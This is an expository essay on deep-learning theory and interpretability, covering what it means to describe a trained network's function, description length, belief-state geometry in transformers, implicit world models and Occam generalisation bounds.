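# Deep-learning theory and the description of learned functions: when a trained network's behaviour can be put in human terms

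## What a trained network is and what a description of it must do

A neural network is a mathematical function that turns one list of numbers into another. The input might be the brightness of every pixel in a photograph, and the output a score for "cat" and a score for "dog". Between them are layers of simple arithmetic, each of which multiplies, adds, sets negative results to zero and passes the results to the next layer. The numbers the network multiplies by and adds are called its weights, or parameters. A computer, rather than a person, finds them by training, which means adjusting them repeatedly until the outputs for a collection of examples are close to the right answers. Deep learning is the use of networks with many layers, and deep-learning theory is the attempt to explain mathematically why the method works and what it produces.

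A network is usually written as f(x; θ), where x is the input and θ is all the weights. When training stops, θ no longer changes and f becomes a fixed mapping from inputs to outputs, called the learned function. Anyone who has the weights can compute it exactly for any input. People generally lack a description of it, meaning a statement of what the function does, or how it does it, that is shorter or clearer than the list of weights. Some learned functions certainly have such a description. It is an open question whether the large and useful ones do, and how anyone would know. People easily misunderstand each other on this question because "describing a network" can mean several different tasks.

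### How training produces a function

A deep-learning system has four ingredients, as Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, set them out. The architecture is the form of f before the weights have values. The data are pairs (x, y), each an input with its right answer, which come from some process in the world that nobody knows exactly (the data-generating process). The loss L(θ) is a single number for how badly the network does on those pairs. The learning rule, in its plainest form, is

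θ(next) = θ(now) − η∇L(θ(now)).

The gradient ∇L gives how steeply the loss rises with each weight. Subtracting η∇L from the weights, where η is a small positive number, moves each weight in the direction that lowers the loss. Training starts from random weights and repeats this step many times.

A toy case makes the quantities concrete. Take inputs made of 20 yes-or-no values, and a network with one middle layer of 1,000 units:

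f(x; θ) = b + a₁·max(0, w₁·x + c₁) + … + a₁₀₀₀·max(0, w₁₀₀₀·x + c₁₀₀₀).

A positive result counts as 1 and anything else as 0. Each w is a list of 20 numbers, so the network has 20,000 + 1,000 + 1,000 + 1 = 22,001 weights. There are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible inputs. Suppose the training data contain 10,000 of them with their correct answers, and the researchers set aside another batch as test data, which they don't use in training.

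Generalisation is good performance on inputs outside the training data, and the training data alone do not guarantee it. There are 2 to the power 1,038,576 functions that get all 10,000 training examples right, and together they give every possible combination of answers on the remaining inputs. A low loss on the training data therefore does not determine which function the training has produced. The toy network is also overparameterised, meaning that it has more weights than training examples. It has more than twice as many, so, roughly speaking, it has room to store the answers one by one. Classical learning theory worked best for models with few parameters, and Simon and colleagues note that real networks generalise better than that theory can guarantee or explain.

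### Why the weights are not enough

Researchers can record every weight, activation (intermediate value) and gradient in a network, and they can rerun any experiment exactly. Simon and colleagues therefore argue that networks are hard to understand because their parts interact in too many ways at once, not because the parts are hidden.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call the full calculation of f(x) for an input x the straightforward explanation. No explanation is more accurate, since it amounts to a formal proof that the network gives the output it gives, but it is nearly useless. In the toy network it runs to 21,000 multiplications, and a reader who checks them all learns the output for only one input. Seiller (2026), in *Mathematical Informatics*, makes a similar point from the theory of computation. One can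 formally treat a network's list of matrices as an algorithm, but people also expect an algorithm to be intelligible and communicable, and the list does little to meet that expectation.

Describing a network by listing its outputs instead of its weights works only for toy networks. There are 2⁷⁸⁴ (about 10²³⁶) possible black-and-white images of 28 by 28 pixels, so nobody could write down a practical network's output for every input.

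### Five things one might describe

Claims that a network is or isn't "simple" often fail to meet because they concern different objects. There are at least five candidates.

The weights are the most literal description of a trained network, but many different lists of weights give the same function. For example, reordering the 1,000 middle units of the toy network changes the list but leaves every output the same. A striking fact about the weights may therefore have nothing to do with what the network does.

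The exact function is the complete table of inputs and outputs, regardless of how the network computes the outputs. A surrogate model, such as a decision tree used in place of the network, is meant to match only this table.

An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure, and many algorithms can compute the same function. Seiller uses the example of two textbook versions of Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers. One version repeatedly subtracts the smaller number from the larger. The other takes the remainder after division in a single step. Any program that carries out the subtraction version also carries out the remainder version, because repeated subtraction is one way to get a remainder. But a program that carries out the remainder version may not carry out the subtraction version, because it may find the remainder some other way. So a single program can implement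 several algorithms, some more detailed than others, and "the algorithm inside the network" may not pick out just one. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) defends a minimal notion of what it takes for a network to implement an algorithm, and accepts that, as a result, some true statements of implementation explain little.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish between function and algorithm by defining two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network. It is explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match what happens inside the network, layer by layer. They borrow terms from the vision scientist David Marr, who separated the goal of a computation, the algorithm that achieves it and the physical implementation. For neural networks, people know essentially everything about the implementation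 but much less about the goal and the algorithm.

A fourth object is the statistics of the network's behaviour, such as its error rate, its average output and how often it outputs 1. These can have a much shorter description than the function. The Bactra Review's *Brainchildren*, a discussion of Daniel Dennett's work on patterns, gives the standard example. An exact record of a long run of coin tosses takes about one bit per toss, but tossing a coin is enough to produce another run with the same statistics. However, statistics can't be used to predict any single case.

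The last kind of description is the training recipe, which consists of the architecture, the loss, the learning rule and the data. Rerunning it from the same random starting point would, in principle, produce the same weights. The recipe specifies how the function was produced but doesn't describe the function itself.

### What a useful description has to do

A description should first be accurate. Fidelity is the closeness of its predictions to the network's outputs, and a fidelity figure is meaningful only for a stated range of inputs. Whether a description is accurate enough also depends on how close a match one wants. Ayonrinde and Jaburi quote Dmitry Vaintrob's maxim that a network is always interpreted at a given scale of precision. They connect this with purpose, since guaranteeing safety requires a finer description than roughly steering the network.

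A description should also be short. The usual measure is description length, the number of bits needed to write the description in a fixed language, and it is usually calculated as a sum of two parts. Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *Why We Care About Understanding*, write it as L(M) + L(D|M), the bits for the model M plus the bits for whatever in the data D the model gets wrong or leaves out. A model compresses the data if this sum is less than the number of bits needed for the raw data. Leaving exceptions out of the model makes it shorter, but they are then counted in the second term.

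A short description doesn't necessarily help anyone understand, though. Queloz and Beckmann contrast Johannes Kepler, who reduced two decades of Tycho Brahe's planetary records to three laws, with an imaginary stenographer who rewrites the same records in shorthand. Both save space, but only Kepler improves anyone's understanding of the heavens. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) holds that compression is necessary for understanding but not sufficient. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) distinguish three measures of an explanation's simplicity: the number of entities it posits, its length in bits, and the length of the shortest program that generates it. They warn that different measures can rank the same explanations differently.

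So we need a third, separate requirement, that a person can use the description in reasonable time. Philosophers of science have worked on what this involves, mostly for theories of nature. Beisbart (2025), in *Digging deeper with deep learning?*, gathers several accounts. Henk de Regt holds that a theory is intelligible to people who can draw inferences from it without doing the exact calculation. Alison Hills requires a set of abilities, including putting the explanation in one's own words and saying what would follow if the facts were slightly different. Both accounts apply well enough to networks, and both rule out the 21,000 multiplications as a usable description.

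Familiar words can make a description seem usable in this way when it isn't. The forum post *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* uses a small causal diagram in which season affects rain and sprinkler use, and both of those wet the pavement. Replacing the labels with random strings leaves the mathematics unchanged, but the diagram no longer looks transparent, because nothing in it ever tied its nodes to rain or sprinklers. A commenter on the post fairly objects that size also matters, since five unlabelled parameters are easier to make sense of than 5,000.

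Finally, a description should hold for cases that its author did not use to build it. Queloz and Beckmann list success on hard new cases and sensible answers to what-if questions among the signs of understanding. Networks allow an unusually direct what-if test, because an experimenter can overwrite an internal value in mid-calculation and watch the output. Two descriptions that agree on every input can predict different results for this test. Researchers have turned several of these requirements into formal scores, but an example small enough to do by hand already shows how meeting one requirement can make another harder to meet.

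### A function of twenty inputs

Let the learned function be a majority vote over the 20 yes-or-no inputs, except that on 1,000 particular inputs it gives the opposite answer. "Majority" needs a rule for ties, incidentally. Ten against ten happens on 184,756 of the inputs, nearly 18%, so a careless one-line description leaves a large part of the function undefined. Say that the answer is 1 when at least 11 of the inputs are 1, and 0 otherwise. Three descriptions then compete:

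| Description | Length | Inputs it gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The full table | 1,048,576 bits | none |
| Majority, except on 1,000 listed inputs | one line plus about 20,000 bits | none |
| Majority | one line | 1,000, or about 0.1% |

The 20,000 bits are 1,000 exceptions at 20 bits each. A code that ignores the order of the list reduces this to about 11,500, which is still much longer than one line. Dropping the list lowers accuracy by a tenth of a per cent, which most people would readily accept.

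Whether they should depends on the range of inputs. The 0.1% is calculated as if all 1,048,576 inputs were equally common. If half the inputs the network receives in use are on the list, the one-line description is wrong half the time. Someone looking for rare failures wants the list and can do without the one-line description.

The exceptions may also have a pattern. If they were the 1,024 inputs whose first ten values form one particular sequence, ten bits would identify all of them, and a second line would replace the list. Nobody can tell from the error rate alone whether the exceptions have such a pattern.

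Two procedures for computing majority can give the same table of inputs and outputs but respond differently to interventions. One keeps a running total and compares it with 11 at the end. The other strikes out ones and zeros in pairs and looks at what remains. If a network keeps a running total, adding 3 to that total should change the answer from 0 to 1 exactly when the true total is 8, 9 or 10. Neither the table nor the description "majority" implies this, so a person who wants to know what happens when someone changes the inside of the network needs more than a description that matches its output on every input.

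Although the function breaks the majority rule 1,000 times, the rule easily counts as real by a well-known test from *Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991), a philosophical paper about whether beliefs exist. Under this test, a pattern exists in some data if there is a description of the data more efficient than the dot-by-dot listing, "whether or not anyone can concoct it". Dennett's example uses printed frames of 900 dots, ten rows of ninety, in which ten black dots alternate with ten white ones and random noise has spoilt some of the dots. Sending a frame dot by dot takes 900 bits. Sending "ten black, ten white, and so on, with the following exceptions" takes fewer, as long as there are not too many exceptions. If each exception to the majority rule takes 20 bits to list, the rule would pass the test with up to about 52,000 exceptions, or 5% of the table, and a better code would allow more.

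Dennett does not think the test picks out one correct description. Sometimes people want the exceptions listed, sometimes they want only the noise rate, and sometimes they ignore the noise. In the paper, two bettors, Jones and Brown, wager on what comes next in a series. Jones uses a crude pattern and allows for many errors. Brown has found some order in what Jones treats as noise, so he predicts better but works much harder, and both get rich. Which description to prefer depends on how dangerous errors are and how much effort one can spend, and the same seems true of networks.

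For a trained network, however, the test is easy to pass. The toy network's 22,001 weights, at 32 bits each, take up about 704,000 bits, a third less than the table, so the weights themselves count as a pattern in the network's behaviour. For an image classifier, the weights are vastly shorter than the table, which nobody could ever write out. A description worth having must be shorter than the weights as well. Because Dennett doesn't require that anyone find the pattern, a pattern can also be real and still be of no help to any human.

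### Two conjectures

In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) hold that a compact recipe need not produce a compact trained network. Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that can learn to recognise objects. After training, millions of weights hold what the network has learned, and nobody they know feels able to say how it tells a cat from a dog.

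Their central reason is about the world more than about networks. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, yet three rules are enough never to lose. Go has no known set of rules like that. The rules for playing it well seem to have a heavy tail, so that after any small number of them, the rest still contain much of what a strong player needs. Everyday knowledge seems even harder to condense. Balloons are made of rubber or foil, children and clowns hold them, and a famous song has red ones. No principle generates these facts, so a system that has to get them right must store them, along with similar facts about thousands of other kinds of object. They also offer some evidence from engineering. With the methods of the time, nobody could readily shrink networks for ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, below about 100,000 free parameters, and the shrunken versions were no more readable.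 They are also unpersuaded by hopes of a summary like temperature and pressure for a gas, because gas atoms are interchangeable and the cells of a brain, which they expect to resemble a trained network in this respect, are not.

The recipe is compact only if it leaves out the training data, which Lillicrap and Kording class as incompressible. Regenerating the weights requires that data. Lillicrap and Kording allow that people may one day understand such a network, that somebody may prove this impossible, or that only minds beyond the human may be capable of it. Since 2019 researchers have recovered algorithms from some small networks, but this has not changed the general picture. Queloz and Beckmann, writing in 2026, still place many deep-learning systems under what they call opaque understanding, which predicts well but is very hard to state or teach. They attribute this to training for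 predictive accuracy alone, without the pressure to explain oneself that shapes human knowledge.

The opposite conjecture is the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi formulated in 2025. Its strong form is that humans can understand everything important to the behaviour of a suitable class of intelligent systems, and its weak form is that they can understand most of it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi regard some version of the principle as a precondition for mechanistic interpretability, the field that looks for causal mechanisms inside networks. If a network relied heavily on what they call alien concepts, which humans could not understand through any translation, the field would have little to offer.

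Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that they give no argument for the truth of this claim, and they leave the "suitable class" for others to define. They do argue for a related claim. A network that predicts new cases well must have picked up structure in the data, because its success would otherwise be a miracle, and structure means compressibility. They also use an analogy from the physicist David Deutsch. Any universal computer can simulate any other, and perhaps any mind of a certain kind can likewise grasp whatever another such mind can. The first argument supports the view that there is something inside the network to find, but it does not show that people could understand it once they had found it. The analogy is suggestive but does not prove that they could.

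Seiller proves that among programs of size n, the share with a much shorter algorithmic description shrinks to zero as n grows, because there are too few short descriptions to cover them all. For example, of the 2 to the power 1,048,576 Boolean functions on 20 inputs, fewer than one in 2 to the power 48,576 has a description shorter than a million bits. The result concerns programs picked at random, and Seiller applies it only to generic settings of a network's weights. It doesn't settle whether a trained network has a short description, because training does not pick functions at random. A network can learn majority vote, for example, which is among the rare functions that have short descriptions.

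The two conjectures also conflict less than they seem to. Lillicrap and Kording ask for a compact description, but Strong Explanatory Optimism allows people as much time as they need, plus memory aids and other tools. A description the size of an encyclopedia would therefore satisfy it if people could follow every entry. In terms of the 20-input function, much of the dispute is about how many exceptions there are, whether they have a pattern, and whether a person who skips them misses anything important. The facts about balloons are such exceptions. Each is easy to read, but there may be far too many for anyone to hold in mind.

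## What the training objective asks for: the network as a statistical estimate

Lillicrap and Kording's point about balloons assumes that a network trained to predict the world must learn whatever oddities the world contains. A few lines of algebra make this assumption precise for the two most common loss functions. They give the function with the lowest possible loss, which depends only on the data-generating process and not on the network's architecture.

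### The function with the lowest loss

Many networks output a probability for each possible answer. A language model, for example, takes a passage of text and gives a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Let p(y|x) be the true probability of answer y given input x, and let q(y|x) be the network's probability for it. The cross-entropy loss on one example is −ln q(y|x), where y is the answer that actually occurred. The loss is zero if the network gave that answer a probability of 1, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches 0. The average over all the answers that the process produces for x is

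−Σ p(y|x) ln q(y|x) = −Σ p(y|x) ln p(y|x) + Σ p(y|x) ln [p(y|x) / q(y|x)].

The first sum on the right is the entropy of the true distribution, which measures how unpredictable the answer is and does not depend on the network. The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far q is from p. It is never negative, because ln t is at most t − 1, with equality only when t = 1. Setting t = q/p shows that the divergence is at least Σp − Σq, and Σp is 1 while Σq is at most 1. The divergence is zero only if q equals p for every answer, so the loss is lowest when the network's probabilities are the true ones.

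Suppose that in some situation the answer is "yes" 70% of the time. The average loss then depends on the network's probability for "yes" as follows, in nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits):

| Network's probability for "yes" | Average loss |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.693 |
| 0.7 | 0.611 |
| 0.9 | 0.765 |
| 0.99 | 1.389 |

The minimum is at 0.7, and the 0.611 nats that remain are the entropy.

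Networks that output a quantity, such as a temperature, are usually trained on squared error. For an output f(x), the average squared error is the variance of y given x plus (f(x) − m)², where m is the conditional mean, the average of y given x. The best output is therefore m. If "yes" has probability 0.7 and is scored as 1, with "no" scored as 0, the average error is 0.21 + (f − 0.7)², which is again lowest at 0.7. But squared error determines less about the distribution of y than cross-entropy does. If a ball lands at −1 or +1 with equal chance, the best output is 0, even though the ball never lands there.

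Anyone who could describe the data-generating process could therefore describe the ideal network without looking inside it. If the true rule for the 20-input example were majority vote with no noise, the ideal learned function would be majority vote. For text or photographs, this replaces one hard problem with another, because no one has yet found a simple way to characterise real data distributions, as Simon and colleagues note.

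The full loss also averages over inputs, weighting each by how often it occurs. If a situation comes up once in a million examples and the network gives "yes" a probability of 0.01 there when the true probability is 0.7, its average loss rises by less than three millionths of a nat. The network's outputs on inputs that never occur don't affect the loss at all. Training also uses a finite sample, in which most long passages of text appear only once. The lowest loss on that sample would come from giving probability 1 to whichever token came next, so the algebra alone can't explain why real networks generalise.

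### Belief states

Describing how to predict a process can be more complicated than describing the process itself. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024), Shai, Marzen and colleagues give the example of a source that emits a 0, then a 1, then a random digit, and repeats. Three hidden states are enough to generate the sequence. But a reader who starts in the middle has to work out which state the source is in.

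After reading 0 and then 1, the reader knows that the random digit comes next. After reading 1 and then 0, two positions in the cycle are equally likely. In both cases the next digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. But the digit after that is certain to be 0 in the first case, and is 1 with probability ¾ in the second. A reader who remembered only the odds for the next digit would soon predict worse than one who remembered the probabilities of the hidden states.

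Those probabilities form what researchers call a belief state, a technical term which doesn't imply that a network believes anything. Bayes' rule updates the belief state η after each new token x:

η(new) = ηT(x) / (the sum of the entries of ηT(x)).

Here T(x) is a table of probabilities for moving from each hidden state to each other one while emitting x. Sources of this kind are called hidden Markov models. With three hidden states, a belief state is three numbers that add up to 1, so one can plot it as a point in a triangle.

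Shai and colleagues tested whether such points appear inside a transformer, the type of network used for most language models. They trained one on sequences from a three-state source called Mess3, whose belief states form a fractal in the triangle. They gave the network only the tokens. When they fitted a linear regression from its activations (64 numbers at each position) to the correct belief states, the fitted points formed the same fractal. A regression fitted on 20% of the inputs also worked on the other 80%. When they shuffled the belief states among the inputs, the fitted points collapsed to the centre of the triangle.

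In Mess3, however, the next-token probabilities already determine the belief state, so a network with accurate outputs might show the fractal for that reason alone. A second source helps test this because many of its 36 belief states share the same next-token probabilities. It emits two random bits and then a third bit that is 1 if the first two differ. Distances between the points in the network matched distances between belief states (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit) much more closely than they matched distances between next-token probabilities (R² = 0.31). The whole arrangement appeared only when the researchers combined activations from all the layers.

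This is strong evidence that the statistical reading can predict something about a network's interior, at least for sources with three to five hidden states and two or three tokens. It doesn't show that the loss alone determines the interior. Shai and colleagues mention a hand-built transformer that solves the three-bit task perfectly without arranging the belief states linearly. They also did not test whether their networks perform Bayesian updates step by step.

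The data explain the belief geometry the network ends up with, but explaining those steps also requires the architecture. Bayes' rule computes each belief from the one before, while a transformer's attention layers combine information from all earlier positions in parallel. In one-layer transformers trained on Mess3 sources, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, found a fractal just after attention that differs from the correct belief geometry. A formula in which each past token adds a separate correction to the starting belief predicts this fractal in detail. The layer after attention then produces the correct geometry.

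More realistic sources would have too many joint states to store separately. Ten independent parts with three states each have 59,049 joint states, but 20 numbers are enough to record a separate belief about each part. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) argues that transformers use this compact form, storing the belief about each part in its own set of directions, perpendicular to the others. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) extends the result to sequences that two interacting agents generate together.

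*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) used text closer to ordinary language. A language model wrote about 102 million tokens while a hidden variable, which moved between neighbouring values on a ring of eight, nudged its word choice. A small transformer trained on this text contained a partial record of the belief state (R² = 0.49). A linear readout of it identified the variable's current value correctly 57.7% of the time, compared with 76.2% for an ideal observer who knew how the text was made and 12.5% for guessing. Much of this success doesn't depend on the ring, since a control network trained on text in which the variable jumped between values at random still reached an R² of 0.41.

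In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) report the most direct test on existing language models. They gave six open models prompts of 20,000 letters generated by 40 hidden Markov models. Linear readouts recovered the belief states with peak R² between 0.83 and 0.99. Replacing the belief state inside the network with a different one moved the network's predictions towards those implied by the new one.

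These figures need some caution, because Balcells and colleagues chose sources that the models could predict well, and because readouts also scored surprisingly high on sequences with little or no hidden structure. The replacement may have worked through the part of the belief that determines the next token. For natural language, *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) calls it an open question whether similar shapes represent things like a word's grammatical role. The shapes may also be curved, since *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) finds that a language model's estimates of an average and a spread lie on curved surfaces, which take a collection of linear readouts to cover.

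### Simple statistics first

In *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (2024), Belrose, Pope and colleagues studied which parts of the true distribution a network learns first by testing image classifiers at many points during training. They altered pictures of one class, such as aeroplanes, so that the average pixel values and the correlations between pixels matched those of another class, such as birds. After about 1,000 training steps, one type of network put more than 40% of the altered pictures in the second class, compared with 10% for random guessing among the ten classes. This tendency faded with further training, as the networks came to depend on more complex structure.

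Belrose and colleagues found a similar order in Pythia, a family of language models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. The relevant statistics there are the frequencies of n-grams, or runs of n consecutive tokens. They generated nonsense text that matched the training data only in how often single tokens occur, or only in how often pairs occur. The models reached their lowest early loss on the single-token text first and on the pair text later. Both losses then rose until about step 1,000. In the larger models they fell again, apparently because those models had begun to infer the statistics of the nonsense from earlier text in the same passage.

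A short description can therefore fit a network well early in training and badly at the end. *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics* (Nguyen, 2024) measured how well n-gram rules still fit a fully trained model. Each rule forms a pattern from up to seven preceding tokens by keeping each one, ignoring it or replacing it with a wildcard, then predicts the next token from how often each candidate followed that pattern in the training data. For a 160-million-parameter transformer trained on simple children's stories, the best-fitting rule agreed with the model's top prediction 79% of the time. For a larger model on Wikipedia text, the figure was 68%. Agreement was closest in contexts where separately trained models gave similar predictions.

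The 79% agreement is high, but Nguyen picked the best rule for each prediction after seeing what the model had predicted. Nguyen therefore calls the result a description and not an explanation, since it doesn't tell a reader in advance which rule will fit. Agreement drops to 57% with a single fixed rule that uses the longest run of preceding tokens found in the training data. Specifying one of the 378 distinct rules takes up to 8.6 bits per token, while the model's own loss on these stories is about 1.6 bits per token. The rules also need a table of counts from a training set of 480 million tokens, so they are not a compact replacement for the network.

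Transformers also don't necessarily become good n-gram predictors when n-grams are all there is to learn. *Can Transformers Learn n-gram Language Models?* (2024) trained them on artificial languages with arbitrary n-gram probabilities, so the ideal function was known exactly. A transformer can represent any such language, but the trained ones did worse than simple counting.

### Taxi routes and planetary orbits

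A network can also reach nearly the lowest possible loss and still lack the structure that generated its data. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, studied sources with a finite set of states and fixed rules for moving between them, such as board games and street maps. They prove that a model recovers the rules exactly if, in every situation, it gives positive probability to all legal next moves and no others.

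Nearly correct prediction is a much weaker condition than exactly correct prediction. Their example is a version of Connect-4 with seven columns, each 1,000 disks high, in which players drop disks until the board is full. A model that ignores the board and always gives each column a probability of 1/7 predicts only legal moves in more than 99% of board states. If the players choose at random among the open columns, this model also has the lowest possible cross-entropy until the first column fills.

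Their main experiment used taxi journeys in Manhattan, on a map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each network received a start and a destination and learned to predict the turns. One trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route 97% of the time. The researchers then forced detours by replacing some of the network's turns with the legal turn it rated least likely. With detours on 1% of turns, the share of valid routes fell from 99% to 66%, and with detours on 10% it fell to 6%. A network trained on random walks did far better, producing valid routes 51% of the time even with detours on 75% of turns. But when the researchers reconstructed a street map from its routes, the map contained impossible streets and flyovers that do not exist.

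The algebra already allows this failure for the shortest-route network. A route with a detour is not the beginning of any shortest route, so it has no weight in the training loss. Even a very low loss therefore gives no reason to expect good directions after a wrong turn.

The verdict on the random-walk network needs revising, because Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found a detailed map in its activations. From these they could identify the current intersection with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of intersections, and could recover where 89% of the legal moves they tested led. When they changed the network's internal position to match another intersection, its next turn usually suited the new location. They trace the bad routes to interference between the overlapping codes for different intersections. The interference is worst when a taxi has made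 at least 60 moves and is still at least 20 moves from its goal. Such cases made up 0.1% of the training data but 5.4% of one of the tests. Strengthening the code for the correct position raised the share of error-free rides in that test from 91.5% to 97.3%.

So bad routes alone don't show that a network lacks a map. The original conclusion still looks right for the networks trained on shortest routes. Beckmann and colleagues could identify only 12.7% of intersections with the same accuracy in the network trained on plain shortest routes, and 17.1% in the one trained on slightly varied shortest routes. They conclude that the training data mattered most, because every random-walk network they examined, large or small, had a much better map than these two.

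In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems, and it predicted planets' positions with an R² above 0.9999. They then trained it further to output the gravitational force on each planet and searched for a formula that matched its answers. Five samples of solar systems gave five different formulas, all nonsensical; one made the force depend on the cosine of the cosine of a planet's mass. A comparison model given the true masses, velocities and relative positions yielded Newton's law every time.

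The loss depended only on positions, which Kepler's ellipses predict without using force. A network that fitted ellipses and one that computed forces could therefore match the ideal function equally well and have the same loss. However, the test is indirect because it shows how the network behaves after further training on a new task, and the taxi case shows that inferring a network's contents from its outputs can be misleading. Still, Vafa and colleagues found a related pattern in the board game Othello. Networks retrained to output the whole board often got it wrong, but the wrong board frequently allowed the same legal moves as the real one. Most of the distinctions the networks had kept were ones that mattered for predicting the next move.

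### Training on rewards

Developers usually train language models further, after the prediction stage, on scores for whole answers. The network produces an answer y to a prompt x, a reward r(x, y) rates it, and training raises the average reward. A common version subtracts a penalty, β times the divergence of the new network q from the original network p₀. The algebra from the start of the section still works, but it leads to a different function:

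q(y|x) = p₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1.

In the earlier case, the original network correctly gives "yes" a probability of 0.7. If the reward is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", and β is 0.5, the best new probability for "yes" is about 0.945. With no penalty, it is 1. Neither number estimates how often "yes" is the right answer in the data. A complete description of the data-generating process would no longer describe the ideal network, because the ideal now depends on the reward. The reward often comes from another trained network, which would need its own description.

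## From good generalisation to a short description

Many researchers share Ayonrinde and Jaburi's view that a network that predicts new cases well must have learned structure that can be compressed. If they are right, there is a short description to find.

### An argument from generalisation

In September 2023 Lucius Bushnaq, an interpretability researcher at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, defended this inference in a public debate with Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who had just published a long critique of the field. Bushnaq argued that when a network has more weights than training examples and still generalises to new inputs, Bayesian statistics implies that its function has low Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. He concluded that the algorithm hidden in the weights must have a description shorter than the weights. This description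 would match the network's behaviour exactly, but would use better units than single neurons.

Bushnaq compared GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, with a polynomial that has as many coefficients as GPT-3 has weights, 175 billion. If fitted to internet text, the polynomial would amount to a lookup table and do terribly on new text. GPT-3 copes with new text, so Bushnaq concluded that the function it computes is simple. He also cited singular learning theory, which replaces the raw count of weights with a smaller effective count.

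Segerie objected that strong chess players memorise what to do in many endgames, when only a queen and a few pawns are left. He suggested that the heuristics inside AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, might be similarly memorised and have no short description. Bushnaq agreed that chess programs and language models store some raw data, such as the name of Tom Cruise's mother. But he thought this was the easy part, because one can set the stored facts aside as a database and study the algorithm that decides when to look things up. He was sure that such an algorithm exists, because chess programs also play well in positions outside their training data.

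The reply is reasonable, but it weakens the original claim, because a short algorithm plus a very large database is not a short description. Lillicrap and Kording's facts about balloons would all be in the database. The reply also holds only if people can separate the network's facts from its algorithm. The step from generalisation to simplicity still needs a proof.

### The Occam bound

There is a theorem close to the one Bushnaq needs. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that it and its relatives have been available for decades and already account for much of what people find puzzling about deep learning. Choose a code that gives each function h its own string of K bits, so that no string is the beginning of another. Then draw n training examples independently. With probability at least 1 − δ, every function in the code satisfies

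test error − training error ≤ √((K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n).

The proof starts from Hoeffding's inequality, by which the chance that the gap exceeds t is at most exp(−2nt²) for a single function chosen before anyone sees the data. A trained network is chosen using the data, so the guarantee has to cover every function that training might produce. Each function is therefore given a share δ·2⁻ᴷ of the permitted failure probability. Because no string is the beginning of another, the shares add up to at most δ. Setting exp(−2nt²) equal to δ·2⁻ᴷ and solving for t gives the formula.

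With a million examples and δ = 0.01, the guarantee depends on the description length as follows:

| Description length | Largest gap the theorem allows |
|---|---|
| 100,000 bits | 0.19 |
| 2.9 million bits | 1.0 |
| 160 million bits | 7.4 |

The last row is for a network with five million weights stored at 32 bits each. Error rates can't differ by more than 1, so a limit of 7.4 rules nothing out. The theorem is useful only for descriptions shorter than about 2.9 bits per training example.

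The code must be fixed in advance. Otherwise a researcher could name the finished network "A", count one letter as its description and claim a nearly perfect guarantee. The theorem works because few functions can have short strings, and any of so few is unlikely to fit a large sample by luck. It doesn't require those functions to be simple in any ordinary sense. Someone could design a code that gives its shortest string to a random-looking table. If that table happened to fit a million examples, the theorem's guarantee would apply to its predictions on new ones.

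This matters for a dispute about what "simple" means. In *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) point out that classical theory connects generalisation with the simplicity of a whole class of models, while recent explanations of deep learning appeal to the simplicity of the individual network that training returns. They hold that no theorem links this second kind of simplicity to generalisation. Wilson is right that the Occam bound applies to single networks, since K belongs to an individual function. But K is small only relative to a code chosen beforehand, and the guarantee comes from how few functions have strings that short. Sterkenburg and colleagues are therefore right to be suspicious when people call a property of one network simplicity without specifying a code.

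### Why the converse fails

By the theorem, a short description implies good generalisation. Bushnaq argues for the converse, but a small example shows that it can fail. The example is about mangoes, an idea taken from Sterkenburg and colleagues, who use them to explain classification.

Suppose a buyer records the colour and softness of a million mangoes, using 32 bits for each measurement, and notes whether each one was good. A simple rule determines which mangoes are good, but 10% of the notes are wrong at random. The nearest-neighbour method predicts that a new mango will be like the most similar one on record. It makes no errors on the training data, because each recorded mango is its own nearest neighbour. For a new mango, its prediction disagrees with the buyer's note when either that note or the neighbour's note is wrong, but not both, which happens about 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18% of the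 time. No method can get this error rate below 10%, because the buyer's notes on new mangoes are wrong that often.

A small change brings the error on new mangoes down to that limit. If a new mango exactly matches one on record, the method copies the old note; otherwise it takes a majority vote among the 101 nearest. The training error is still zero, so the method reproduces all 100,000 wrong notes. But new mangoes almost never match exactly, and a vote of 101 is almost never wrong except near the boundary between good and bad. The method has memorised the noise yet predicts about as well as any method could, which statisticians call benign interpolation.

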